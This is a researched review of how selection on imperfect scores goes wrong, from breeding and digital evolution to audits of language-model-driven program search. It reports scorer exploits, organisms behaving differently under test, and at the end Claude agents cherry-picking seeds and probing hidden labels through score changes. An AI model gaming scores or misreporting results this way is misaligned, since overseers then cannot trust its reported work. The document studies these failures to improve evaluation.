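When the noise has twice the spread of the mutations, γ_c is 1/3, which means 46 parents out of 100,000. At three times the spread it is 1/2, or 316 parents, and at ten times it is 0.82, or about 12,000. These numbers are rough because real populations approach the formula very slowly as they grow.

The reversal is surprising because this noise has thin tails and is independent of the genotype, and the model contains no exploits. In a single round of selection, such noise can make a stricter cut pointless, but not harmful. The harm comes from losing the rare best genotypes. Suppose 100,000 children have identical parents with genotype 0, and the noise has three times the spread of the mutations. The best child's genotype will be about 10.8 times the average size of a mutation.

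- **Ten parents.** The cut falls at a phenotype of about 26. The best child passes only if luck adds another 15, which has a chance of about 1 in 300.
- **Ten thousand parents.** The cut falls at about 5, and the best child passes with a chance of 92%.

Choosing ten thousand parents usually keeps the genotype at 10.8, which later generations can build on, while the best genotype among ten parents is typically about 3. The average genotype of the chosen parents is almost the same, 0.75 with ten parents and 0.72 with ten thousand, so the stricter rule looks slightly better when judged on one generation.

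When γ is below γ_c, selection never picks the best genotype, and Talyigás and colleagues call this selection of the luckiest. Above γ_c it always does, which they call selection of the fittest. Weakening selection beyond γ_c also has a drawback, because the population then carries more mediocre parents than necessary. If the noise is less spread out than the mutations, there is no reversal, at least for the sharply peaked (Laplace) distributions they analyse in detail. A very high phenotype then comes mostly from a high genotype, and keeping just a few parents gives the fastest progress.

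Too much selection also reduces diversity, measured in the model as the average number of generations back to the latest common ancestor of two random individuals. Under selection of the luckiest, this number is only about 1/μ, or three generations in the example, regardless of population size, while under selection of the fittest it grows with the logarithm of N. Talyigás and colleagues derive these values from a closely related, exactly solvable model, and their simulations broadly agree.

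The same pattern appears with normally distributed noise and with sexual reproduction, but it is still a result about a model. A proposed test uses microbes that must swim through a tube, with the experimenter deciding what share of the best swimmers may reproduce. For a designed search, the model implies that the right number of parents depends on how noisy each score is. AlphaEvolve reduced this kind of noise by running its matrix programs from several random starts.

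### When the error is inherited

Offspring don't inherit a parent's luck in a trial, but they do inherit traits that make its score misleading. The offspring of the warehouse robot's controller B inherit its gait, which needs too much grip, so selection in the simulator can widen the gap between simulated and real performance over generations, just as it builds up real ability.

Breeders deal with the same problem whenever they select on one trait in the hope of improving another. Walsh (2018), in *Lecture 6*, a set of course notes on quantitative genetics, derives the expected change per generation in the trait that nobody selected on, called the correlated response. With the score as the selected trait and the goal as the other, it is

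CR = i × h_M × h_G × r_A × σ_G.

- i is the selection intensity, the number of standard deviations by which the chosen parents outscore the average. It is 0.80 when the breeder keeps the best half, 1.76 for the best tenth and 2.67 for the best hundredth.
- h_M and h_G are the square roots of the heritabilities of score and goal. Heritability is the share of the variation that parents pass on.
- r_A is the genetic correlation, which measures how far the inherited parts of score and goal go together.
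- σ_G is the standard deviation of the goal trait.

Suppose h_M is 0.7, h_G is 0.5, r_A is 0.4 and σ_G is 10 units. Keeping the best tenth improves the goal by about 2.5 units per generation, and keeping the best hundredth improves it by about 3.7. If r_A is −0.4, the goal gets worse by the same amounts. The sign of r_A determines whether the goal improves or worsens, and stronger selection only makes the change faster. Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula gives the same reversal if c is less than −a, but their condition on the variances rules out that case.

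An observed correlation between two traits can be a poor guide to r_A. Well-fed animals may be both heavy and healthy, but breeding from the heaviest won't produce healthier offspring if the link came only from the food. In Walsh's example, the parents chosen for one trait are also 5 units above average on a second trait with a heritability of 0.3. The response in the second trait could be positive, negative or zero, so multiplying 5 by 0.3 to get 1.5 doesn't reliably predict it.

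By the same formula, a proxy can be worth using even when the goal is measurable. Suppose floor tests of the robot are noisy, with h_G = 0.5, and so slow that the designer can keep only the best fifth. The simulator is more consistent, with h_M = 0.9, and fast enough to keep the best hundredth. Even if r_A is only 0.6, selection in the simulator improves performance on the floor about twice as fast as selection on the floor itself. This holds for one generation at a time, and r_A can change. For example, part of r_A may come from temporary associations between genes, which decay.

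### Hens in crowded cages

A farmer who keeps hens in shared cages wants each cage to produce many eggs. The obvious score is the number of eggs each hen lays, but a hen may lay more by bullying her cage mates. If she lays 10 extra eggs a year and causes each of her eight companions to lay 2 fewer, her score rises by 10 but the cage's output falls by 6. Walsh treats the same trait in two environments as two correlated traits, so a hen that lays well alone may not lay well in company.

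Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, changed the score. Starting in 1982, he housed each family of hens from the same father together in a shared cage, and selected or rejected the family as a group. Bullying then lowered the score it had previously raised. Between generations 2 and 6 the results were:

| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens dying per year | 68% | 8.8% |
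| Average survival in the year | 169 days | 348 days |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Total egg mass per hen | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

Most of the gain in survival came by the third generation. The death rate in the final generation was about the same as the 9.1% in an unselected line kept one hen to a cage, and Muir concluded that farmers might no longer need to trim these hens' beaks to stop them injuring one another. The size of the fall in deaths is less certain than its direction, because the comparison starts at generation 2, conditions may have differed between years, and the unselected line did not live in shared cages.

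Muir's figures also lack a matching line selected on individual performance. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* provides one in an experiment on Japanese quail. Breeders selected two lines for weight at six weeks while limiting access to food. In one line they counted only a bird's genetic effect on its own weight, and in the other they also counted its effect on its cage mates. After 23 rounds, the line selected on both effects had gained 0.52 grams per hatch, with an uncertainty of 0.25. The line selected only on a bird's own weight had gained nothing, and its deaths had risen by 0.32 per hatch. Selection in that line had improved each bird's own capacity to grow but worsened its effect on its cage mates, and the two changes cancelled out.

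*The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* reports similar contrasts in other species. Selecting whole groups changed the population size of flour beetles and the leaf area of the laboratory plant *Arabidopsis*, while selecting individuals changed neither. These results fit the formula if r_A between individual and group performance is near or below zero, though only the group scores showed how much useful variation there was.

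### Four ways to break the link

Manheim and Garrabrant classify these failures by what breaks the link between score and goal. In the simplest kind, which they call regressional, the score is the goal plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for noise. This affects every inexact score. The example with two normal distributions is one case, and the model of Talyigás and colleagues repeats it over generations. *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest variant to beat, because a designer who knows the distributions can work out how much to discount a high score. In the normal example, that means halving every score. The same candidate still ranks first, so the designer gets a more accurate estimate of its quality but selects the same design.

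In the extremal variant, selection pushes designs into a region where the usual relationship between score and goal no longer holds. The scorer may rely on a simplification that was accurate only for ordinary designs, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the relationship itself may change, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. The exploits in the first table are examples of this variant, because the score tracks the goal for 999 candidates in 1,000 and is unrelated to it for the last one. The thick-tail results describe how much damage this does, but applying them requires already knowing how ξ behaves at the extremes.

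The causal variant arises when acting on the measure changes how it relates to the goal. If someone uses a map of wind speeds to choose sites for many windmills, the windmills will slow the wind and make the map wrong. The equation M = G + ξ describes correlations, not causes, so it can't be used to distinguish intervention from selection. The quail come closer to this variant, because each selected bird was also part of the others' environment.

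In the adversarial variant, another agent manipulates the measure for its own aims. The usual example, which may be a legend, is that officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. None of the models above covers this, because their candidates have no aims. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) was an early attempt to measure how language models fare by a trusted "gold" score when they are optimised against a learned proxy. It also left this variant out, because the models of the time were too weak to manipulate the proxy, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a 2024 proof that a common safeguard, penalising a model for moving far from its starting behaviour, can fail even without an adversary. The proof shows that if the proxy reward has a thick tail, some behaviour always exists that earns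 an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a low true reward while incurring only a small penalty.

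## What do evolved solutions do when the score leaves something out?

In the calculations above, the difference between score and goal is a random number attached to each design. In a working system it has a definite cause, such as a requirement nobody wrote down or a mistake in the simulator. Many of the best-known cases come from the collection by Lehman and colleagues, who asked for anecdotes on the mailing lists of digital evolution researchers, received more than 90, and published 27 as first-hand accounts. They group the stories by the kind of surprise, but grouping the exploits by what the score lacked is more useful to a designer, because each kind of gap needs a different fix.

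### Requirements nobody stated

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures with bodies made of connected blocks and joints controlled by a simple neural network. He hoped they would walk or crawl, and scored each creature by its average speed over the ground in a ten-second trial. The early winners were tall, rigid towers that fell over. Some somersaulted on landing, which carried them further.

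The search favoured tall towers that fall over because any extra height raises the score at once, while walking scores nothing until several joints move in the right order. A uniform tower 10 metres tall that topples without slipping moves its centre 5 metres sideways. Over ten seconds, that averages half a metre per second with no working joints, and a tower twice as tall scores twice as much.

Sims's score did not require the creature to keep moving by its own effort. He fixed this by giving each creature time to settle before he began measuring, so a tower would already have fallen.

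Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, scoring them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm. A few produced a tall tower that stood still, since its centre of gravity was high from the start. Krcah then changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, so a motionless tower would score nothing. Some of the new creatures seemed to jump nearly ten times as high. When he watched them, he saw that they were made of a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, so the foot swung upwards.

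The repair failed because a tall body could still substitute for jumping under the second score. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, writes that experimenters usually patch the fitness function, see a different exploit appear, and patch the function again.

### Tests that a broken program can pass

GenProg, a system from 2009, repairs faulty computer programs by evolving them, and scores each variant by the number of tests it passes. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a talk by one of its creators, describes an early case in which MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only whether the output was in order. The repaired program always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no items that could be out of order. The tests should also have checked that the output contained the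 same numbers as the input.

GenProg did something similar with a web server that had a security hole in the function that accepts data from visitors. It removed the function. None of the server's five tests, such as fetching the home page, used that function, so the score stayed perfect. Adding a sixth test that did use it produced a good repair. Deletion is also an easy step for GenProg, because its mutations only delete, copy or reorder existing code.

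In another experiment, the tests compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. One variant deleted the file, and the comparison then gave every variant full marks. More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because the variant had changed the scorer itself. The same danger arises with agents that rewrite their own code. The fix is to keep the scorer's files where variants can't write to them.

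Weimer recommends checking whether an empty program, one that loops forever, or one that always crashes could pass each test. This takes little effort, but it can't make a test suite complete. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, a retrospective by GenProg's creators, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out that for any partial specification, someone can write a program that satisfies it but fails the full one.

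They also give cases where what the score left out hardly mattered. GenProg repaired a fault in OpenLDAP, a directory server, by deleting a loop that checked very large request tags. This limited the tags to 127, but the software defines only 30, so in practice the program behaves as it does with the developers' own fix. Another repair closed a security hole in a web server's software but also disabled some text replacements. When the researchers replayed 12,000 past requests, the share of changed responses was not statistically different from zero. Deleting the sorting function from a sorting program defeats its purpose, but an operator whose server is under attack may gladly give up a feature that almost nobody uses.

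### Errors in the simulator

William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to find something like the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search put every atom at the same point in space, an impossible arrangement to which the model assigned a very low energy. The physicists corrected the model, but the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. This is an example of the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

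*Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes programs evolved to control an aircraft brake. An incoming plane hooks onto a cable, and a computer slows it by pressing on two drums attached to the cable. The programs had to stop planes of 4 to 25 tonnes, arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second, without overstressing the plane or the pilot. Lehman and colleagues recount that nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately, which made Feldt suspicious. These programs produced a force too large for the simulator's number format. A number that outgrows its format can roll over to zero, as a car's odometer does after its last digit. The simulator then recorded no force on the aircraft and awarded a perfect score. The error appeared only at enormous forces, so tests of moderately hard braking would not have revealed it.

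Feldt wanted many different programs for the same job, so that they would not all share the same fault. He evolved 80 of them under 16 different settings. He warns, however, that the evaluation environment is "a single point of failure". Programs that differ in every other way can share an exploit if they evolved in the same faulty simulator.

Evolution can also favour the designs that a simulator models least accurately. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking larger time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. With large time steps, their bottom cells could sink into the floor between one step and the next, and the simulator then pushed them out again. Each push added energy that had no physical source, and the robots vibrated across the floor. The team responded by raising the minimum robot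 size, increasing the damping on contact with the ground and adjusting the time steps.

### Patterns in the test

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, asked whether neural networks with separate modules forget less when they learn something new. They presented evolving networks with a series of objects. Each network chose whether to eat each object, and received a reward for eating food or a punishment for eating poison. Which objects were edible changed at random every generation, so the networks had to learn the answer within a lifetime because they could not inherit it.

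At one stage, some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Food and poison had always alternated, so a network could score well without identifying the objects. It only had to eat every second one, using its latest reward to keep in step. Such a network is much simpler than one that learns, so a search is likely to find it sooner. The researchers had randomised which objects were edible but not the order in which food and poison appeared. The exploit disappeared once they randomised the order too.

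The same causes explain other stories in the collection.

| What the score lacked | What the designers wanted | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| A stated requirement | A better set of lenses for an optical instrument | A design twice as good as the previous best, with one lens over 20 metres thick |
| A stated requirement | A map of underground rock, worked out from the echoes of explosions | High-scoring heaps of angular rocks that an expert dismissed at once |
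| A complete test | Repaired programs that use little processor time | Programs that sleep forever |
| A complete test | A strong player of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board | Moves so far away that opposing programs ran out of memory and forfeited |
| A correct simulator | Creatures that swim | Creatures that twitch small body parts and gain speed from errors in how the simulator calculates fast motion |
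| A correct simulator | Game robots that walk around walls | A wiggle that carries the robots up and over the walls |

### Slow in the test, fast outside it

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. A mutation could help an organism in two ways. It could enable the organism to perform a rewarded task and so copy itself faster, or it could make the organism less vulnerable to later mutations. Ofria wanted to study the second effect alone, so he tried to block every increase in copying speed:

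1. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and put the mutant in a separate test environment.
2. There it measured how fast the mutant copied itself.
3. If the mutant copied faster than its parent, the system removed it. Otherwise the mutant stayed in the population.

Copying rates should then have stopped improving. They held steady at first but later began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. Such a mutant seemed not to copy at all in the test, so the system kept it. It then copied faster than its parent in the main environment, where the inputs were different.

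Ofria then gave the test random inputs like those in the main environment. This helped, but copying rates kept rising because the organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time, at random. An organism that did a task half the time had an even chance of looking slow when the system measured it. It had to look slow only once, because the system tested new mutants but not their exact copies. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors.

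Lehman and colleagues compare the first trick to playing dead in front of a predator, though these organisms are short programs with no plan and no awareness of being tested. Suppose 1,000 different mutations each make an organism copy 10% faster in the main environment. For 999 of them, the mutant also copies faster in the test, so the system removes it. The last mutation makes the code stall on the test's inputs, so the system returns that mutant to the population. Its descendants' numbers then grow by 10% relative to the rest in every generation. Starting from one organism in 10,000, they make up half the population after about 97 generations.

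Selection thus favored slow copying in the test and fast copying outside it, and the population evolved to do both. Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial variant requires an agent with its own aims. Ofria's population produced a similar outcome without one, so a designer can't infer intention just because a system behaves differently under test.

### Images that only a classifier recognises

A scorer can also be a neural network trained on examples. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved pictures and scored them with AlexNet, an image classifier trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. A picture's score for a class was the classifier's confidence that it belonged there. The search kept the best picture so far for each class. It repeatedly mutated a randomly chosen one of these, and the new picture replaced the stored one in any class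 where it scored higher.

Nguyen and colleagues tried two ways of storing a picture. The first stored every pixel separately and produced images that looked like television static. After 20,000 generations, the classifier's median confidence in these images was only about 22%, though pictures for 45 of the classes reached 99%. The second stored a formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. After 5,000 generations, the median confidence was 88%, similar to that for real photographs. People who did not know the intended class could not recognise the objects.

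The pictures shared some features with the objects AlexNet took them for. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. AlexNet's task was to tell classes apart, so a picture needed only the features that distinguish a class, not the whole object. Repeating a feature often raised AlexNet's confidence a little further, even when no real object would have so many copies.

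The formulas could produce recognisable pictures when people did the scoring instead. On the website Picbreeder, people had used the same encoding and chosen the parents by eye. They had bred images that other people could recognise and that AlexNet often labelled in a similar way.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to make classifiers harder to fool by retraining them with the fooling images as a separate class, then running the evolution again. For classifiers of handwritten digits, evolution still produced new fooling images after many rounds of retraining.

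Classifiers developed after AlexNet have the same weakness. *SPOOF* (2025) repeats both kinds of evolution on modern classifiers and still obtains confident answers for meaningless pictures. ViT-B/16, which uses the newer transformer design, was the most easily fooled, and retraining on fooling images gave only partial protection. CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a text, has a related fault. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) presents single images that CLIP rates as better matches for the titles of famous artworks than the artworks themselves. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) alters photographs so heavily that CLIP, used in place of a human viewer, identifies only 33% of them, while the classifier under attack still gets 100% right.

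Adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to label images correctly even after someone has altered them to mislead it, changes what a high score means. Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, adjusted images to maximise the class scores of one such classifier and obtained realistic pictures. According to *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), the same procedure with an ordinary classifier makes only imperceptible, meaningless changes. These methods follow the slope of the score and do not evolve a population, so an evolutionary search might still find exploits in a robust classifier. But they do show that a better scorer can make a rule as simple as "maximise the confidence" work.

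### What 27 stories can establish

An anecdote can prove that an exploit is possible and, if the researchers traced its cause, explain how it works. Fixing the exploit often tests that explanation. Randomising the order of the objects would not have stopped the alternating networks if they had been using some other cue.

The collection can't show how often exploits occur, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprises and picked the best ones, and nobody counted the searches that ran without any. They conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution, and they may well be right, since they draw on the experience of dozens of researchers. But the 27 chosen stories would look much the same whether exploits turned up in one search in ten or one in a thousand. Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey of how often researchers are surprised, though even that would miss exploits that nobody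 noticed. The famous exploits are conspicuous, like the 20-metre lens, but researchers could easily overlook a simulator error that adds 3% to a robot's speed.

However, the literature may understate how often exploits occur. Lehman explains that experimenters tend to regard an exploit as their own mistake, fix it before the final experiment and leave it out of the paper. Measuring the actual rate requires studies that examine every run, as some work on language-model-driven evolution now does.

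### When the surprise was a better design

A suspiciously good score may also be genuine. Babak Hodjat's team evolved rules for a multiplexer, which passes on one chosen input out of several, and got a solution that seemed to have too few rules to work. The researchers expected to find a bug in the scorer, but they checked every possible case and the solution was right in all of them. It relied on the order in which the system evaluated the rules, which made some conditions unnecessary.

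Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. The textbook solution connects each light sensor to the opposite wheel, so that the robot steers by small corrections. Many of the evolved robots spun their way to the light instead. Spinning worked at higher speeds than the textbook method and coped better with differences between individual robots, although it looked inefficient. The spinning robots also got stuck in corners less often. Spinning was easier to find, too, because a large share of the possible settings produce it, while the textbook method needs finely balanced settings.

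Whether an unexpected solution improves the system or exploits the score sometimes depends on what the designer wants. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage, so they searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how much each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot could not walk with all six feet in the air, but the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. That gait is useful if the robot's feet are damaged. In another experiment, digital organisms had to follow a trail of food but could not sense where it ended. The researchers expected even the best organism to take one step too many, but one evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end. This was a perfect solution for that trail, though a counter fixed to one length would fail on a longer trail.

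Exploits have also exposed faults that people wanted to know about. An evolved player of the Atari game Q\*bert raised the record from about 24,000 points to nearly a million by using a bug. The game's original developers had not known about the bug, though they had worked on a different version. In a robot arm simulator, evolution suddenly took five times as long. The researchers watched the arm whip its elbow round to turn its whole body, and realised that a recent change to the simulator had disabled the main motor.

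Feldt later proposed using evolution to find bugs in software, an idea that helped start the field of search-based software engineering. Lehman suggests testing AI systems the same way, by evolving a wide range of situations to uncover rare failures before the systems are in use, and gives the fooling images as an early example.

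## How much of a reported gain in language-model-driven evolution is real?

Systems like AlphaEvolve keep the code and score of every variant, so researchers can later check what a search found. A reported gain may shrink when they do. This can happen because the winning program exploits the scorer, because the evolutionary method used more computing than the method it beat, or because the program fits the data used to select it and does worse on new data.

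### Three transactions out of 300

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 600 runs, 40 for each combination of five tasks and three methods. In each run, the model gpt-5-mini edited programs for 200 rounds. The methods were OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve; AdaEvolve, an adaptive variant; and EvoX, which also evolves its own rule for selecting parents.

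The two mathematical tasks are packing circles into a square and the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The other tasks are scheduling database transactions, broadcasting data cheaply across a network (Cloudcast) and scheduling requests to language models (PRISM).

The most striking result was in transaction scheduling, where AdaEvolve's best program scored five times as high as the best program written without evolution. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) had described this program a month earlier. The score is 1,000,000/(1 + T), where T is the schedule's duration. The best complete schedule took 227 units of time and scored 4,386. AdaEvolve's took 46 and scored 21,277 because it scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the scorer didn't check that all of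 them were included.

Selection then spread the exploit, because edited copies of a program that uses it also skip most of the work. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the exploit, and more than a third of all candidates scored at the exploit's level.

Oved and colleagues reran the leading programs and counted only those that placed every transaction. AdaEvolve's lead over independent sampling fell from 5.06 times to 1.02 times. On Cloudcast, they found programs that gave the simulator their own description of the network, with false prices. Rerunning such a program reproduces the false score, so the researchers had to compare the network it supplied with the real one.

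This audit also measures how often exploits occur, which collections of anecdotes can't. In transaction scheduling, the best program in 3 of 120 runs produced an incomplete schedule. On PRISM, 22 of 120 runs would have ended with a program that served about 2% of requests if the researchers had not screened such programs out. On the two mathematical tasks, where the scorers check the whole output, no run's best program was an exploit. But even a low rate matters to someone who runs many searches and keeps only the top score. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 scheduling runs contained the 3-of-300 exploit, so a study with three runs would have had about a 15% chance of encountering it, while a study with all 40 was certain to report it as the winner.

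A similar exploit led to a public correction in February 2025. The Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write faster code for graphics processors. It reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times on common operations, but outside users tested the code within days and could not reproduce some of them. The company acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some programs avoid the correctness check, and said it would revise its paper.

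### Equal attempts and equal costs

Studies of these systems usually compare methods after an equal number of candidate programs. But an evolving method's prompt must include the parent program and part of the archive, which both grow during a run, while an independent sample needs only the task description. Oved and colleagues therefore counted tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. An evolved candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, and an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. With the same number of tokens, independent sampling gets about six times as many attempts as it does in the usual comparison. The evolving methods also differ from one another in token use, by up to 1.9 times on a single task.

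The table gives the best score from evolution divided by the best score from independent sampling, after removing the exploits. Both used the same number of tokens. Each range covers the three methods.

| Task | gpt-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | not run |
| Cloudcast | 0.99–1.05 | not run | 1.53–1.59 |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | not run |
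| Transaction scheduling | 1.02–1.04 | not run | 1.15–1.25 |
| PRISM | 1.00 | not run | 1.06–1.15 |

With gpt-5-mini, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 task-method pairs and by 23 to 28% on the three Heilbronn pairs. On the remaining pair, OpenEvolve on Cloudcast, evolution did slightly worse than sampling, though the 95% interval of 0.97 to 1.12 includes a tie.

Exploits mattered far more than accounting in Oved and colleagues' figures, although the researchers conclude that these systems' margin is often an accounting artefact. Measuring budgets in tokens lowered evolution's average ratio only from 1.09 to 1.07, whereas leaving the exploits in would have raised it to about 1.35. The extra attempts this gave sampling helped so little because sampling had nearly stopped improving. The last doubling of the sample did not raise its best score on circle packing, and raised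 it by 1.4% on Heilbronn and 3.6% on Cloudcast.

The table may also understate what evolution adds. The comparison stopped at 28 to 48 million tokens because the independent samples ran out, so it used only about a fifth of the evolutionary data. Evolution's scores were still rising at that point, so Oved and colleagues call their margins lower bounds.

A small percentage lead can also be a large difference. On circle packing, a 4% lead over independent sampling is about 0.1 on a best score of 2.636. Recent records for that problem differ by about 0.0001, so independent sampling fell far short of them.

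Whether evolution is worth its cost depends on the model as well as the task. On Cloudcast, PRISM and transaction scheduling, the nine ratios average 1.02 with gpt-5-mini and 1.30 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Results from the first two models had suggested that the task was the deciding factor.

### Many short runs or a few long ones

A budget of 8,000 candidates allows 40 runs of 200 rounds, fewer longer runs, or more shorter ones. In their September study, Oved and colleagues used the logged runs to calculate the expected best score for every split up to that size. The best split varied a great deal. With a tenth of the budget on PRISM, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 rounds, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 rounds.

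The number of runs also changed the ranking of the methods. On Cloudcast, EvoX came last when each method had one run and first when each had forty. A method whose runs vary widely gains more from repeated runs, because only its best run counts.

The October audit weakens this example because one of the Cloudcast programs with false prices had the highest score of any in EvoX's forty runs. Some of the apparent benefit of repetition may therefore have come from an exploit. AdaEvolve reached its best scheduling score after only 40 rounds, and the September study takes this as evidence that further rounds were wasted. But that score belonged to the 3-of-300 program, so it shows only when the exploit appeared and doesn't tell us when real improvement ended. The Heilbronn result is less open to this doubt. AdaEvolve led with one run and EvoX led with forty, though by less than 1%.

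### How much machinery a search needs

Another way to test these systems is to keep inheritance, which independent sampling lacks, and remove everything else. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) keeps only the best program so far, with no archive and no mechanism for maintaining diversity. Its method prompts a model for 64 or 512 edits of that program, runs them all, and replaces the program with the best edit if that edit scores at least as well.

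This approach reached 2.635983 on packing 26 circles in under five hours on eight GPUs, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.635863. On Paul Erdős's problem of how little two complementary functions can overlap, where lower is better, it reached 0.380898, compared with AlphaEvolve's 0.380923. It also beat repeated edits of the original program on circle packing and found the best single result on the Erdős problem.

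On the third task, which concerns sums and differences of sets of whole numbers, every method stopped at about 96% of AlphaEvolve's score, probably because the starting program considered only numbers below 250. The best known sets contain numbers that may be in the millions. When Beck and colleagues removed the starting program, mentioned the size of the known sets in the prompt and switched to another model, they reached 99%.

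On the Erdős problem, they also added parts of the larger systems back one at a time: several top programs as parents, randomly chosen or deliberately dissimilar programs, 64 separate populations, and feedback from running the code. None helped significantly, and most lowered the score. Each task used a different model, and each method had only three runs, so small differences between methods mean little.

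*Hill Sampling* found that inheritance helps in circle packing. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested on a much larger scale whether anything more than inheritance helps. A harness is the set of rules for choosing which earlier programs the model edits next. They tested 30 harnesses with four models on three problems, using 3.1 million candidate programs. The baseline, as in *Hill Sampling*, always edits the best program so far. They ran it 30 or 100 times for each of the 12 combinations of model and problem to measure how much its results vary by chance. They ran every other harness five times.

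The strongest harness edited the best program 80% of the time and a randomly chosen earlier program the other 20%. In repeated draws from the baseline's runs, it won on most of the 12 combinations 91% of the time, compared with 3% for the full OpenEvolve recipe. A harness no better than the baseline would have a 2.3% chance of doing as well as the strongest one. But selecting the best of 30 harnesses inflates the winner's apparent quality, just as selecting the best of many designs does, because one may easily get lucky. After correction for this, the probability rises to 68%, and no harness was reliably better than the baseline.

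Gupta and colleagues did better by choosing the harness during the search. In one schedule, they started 12 runs with different harnesses and kept the best 5 after a quarter of the rounds, 2 after half and 1 after three quarters. This used as many rounds as five full runs and raised the average score from 84.35% to 85.75%. Nearly 90% of that gain came from Heilbronn.

So in two quite different experiments, Heilbronn stood out as a task where more elaborate search helps. Oved and colleagues explain that a good Heilbronn program can be improved through many successive edits. *FML-bench* (2026) compares six AI agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks. A simple method that always builds on its best result nearly matched the best tree search, which explores several lines of work at once. The results suggest a more general pattern, in which simple methods tend to do well where improvements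 are plentiful and broader search where they are rare. An agent that switched to broader search when it stopped improving beat all six.

All these results fit the view that inheritance helps on some tasks, while complicated rules for choosing parents seldom add much. They don't establish how much inheritance helps in general. Both *Hill Sampling* and Gupta and colleagues compared methods using equal numbers of candidates rather than equal numbers of tokens, so they leave open the accounting question that Oved and colleagues raised.

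### Winners that suit the validation data

Circle packings can be scored exactly, but a machine-learning model is usually scored on a sample of examples called a validation set. Suppose a search trains 1,000 models that would all be right 80% of the time on new data, and tests each on the same 1,000 examples. Their scores would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If the models' errors were independent, the best score would be about 84%, an apparent gain of four points even though no model is better than the others. Variants in a real search make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is smaller.

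Evolution can add to this by building on the variant that won by luck. In *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, Akhbari (2026) calls the downside of such selection an "overfitting tax" and points out that it depends on the total number of variants the search evaluates, so spreading them over more generations doesn't necessarily reduce it.

The best-known measurement comes from MLE-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents enter past machine-learning competitions and win medals for their scores on hidden test data. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites an experiment by Toledo and colleagues (2025) in which selecting final entries by test score instead of validation score raised the share of competitions with a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. The agents had often produced a medal-winning model but submitted a different one. The figure probably overstates the loss, because selecting by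 test score also favors entries that were lucky on the test data.

*AIRA_2* gives two causes for the gap. Agents sometimes game their self-reported scores, and the search uses the same validation set to guide its steps and to choose the final entry. Random variation between runs adds error. Akhbari describes how AIRA_2 splits the data into three parts, with one for training, one for guiding the search and one that stays hidden until the run ends.

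Luck and cheating can be hard to tell apart. In another system that Akhbari describes, nine Claude agents searched for better ways to train a model on weak labels. Some ran a method privately with many random seeds and shared only the best result. Others submitted both possible labels for a hidden example and learned the right one from the change in score.

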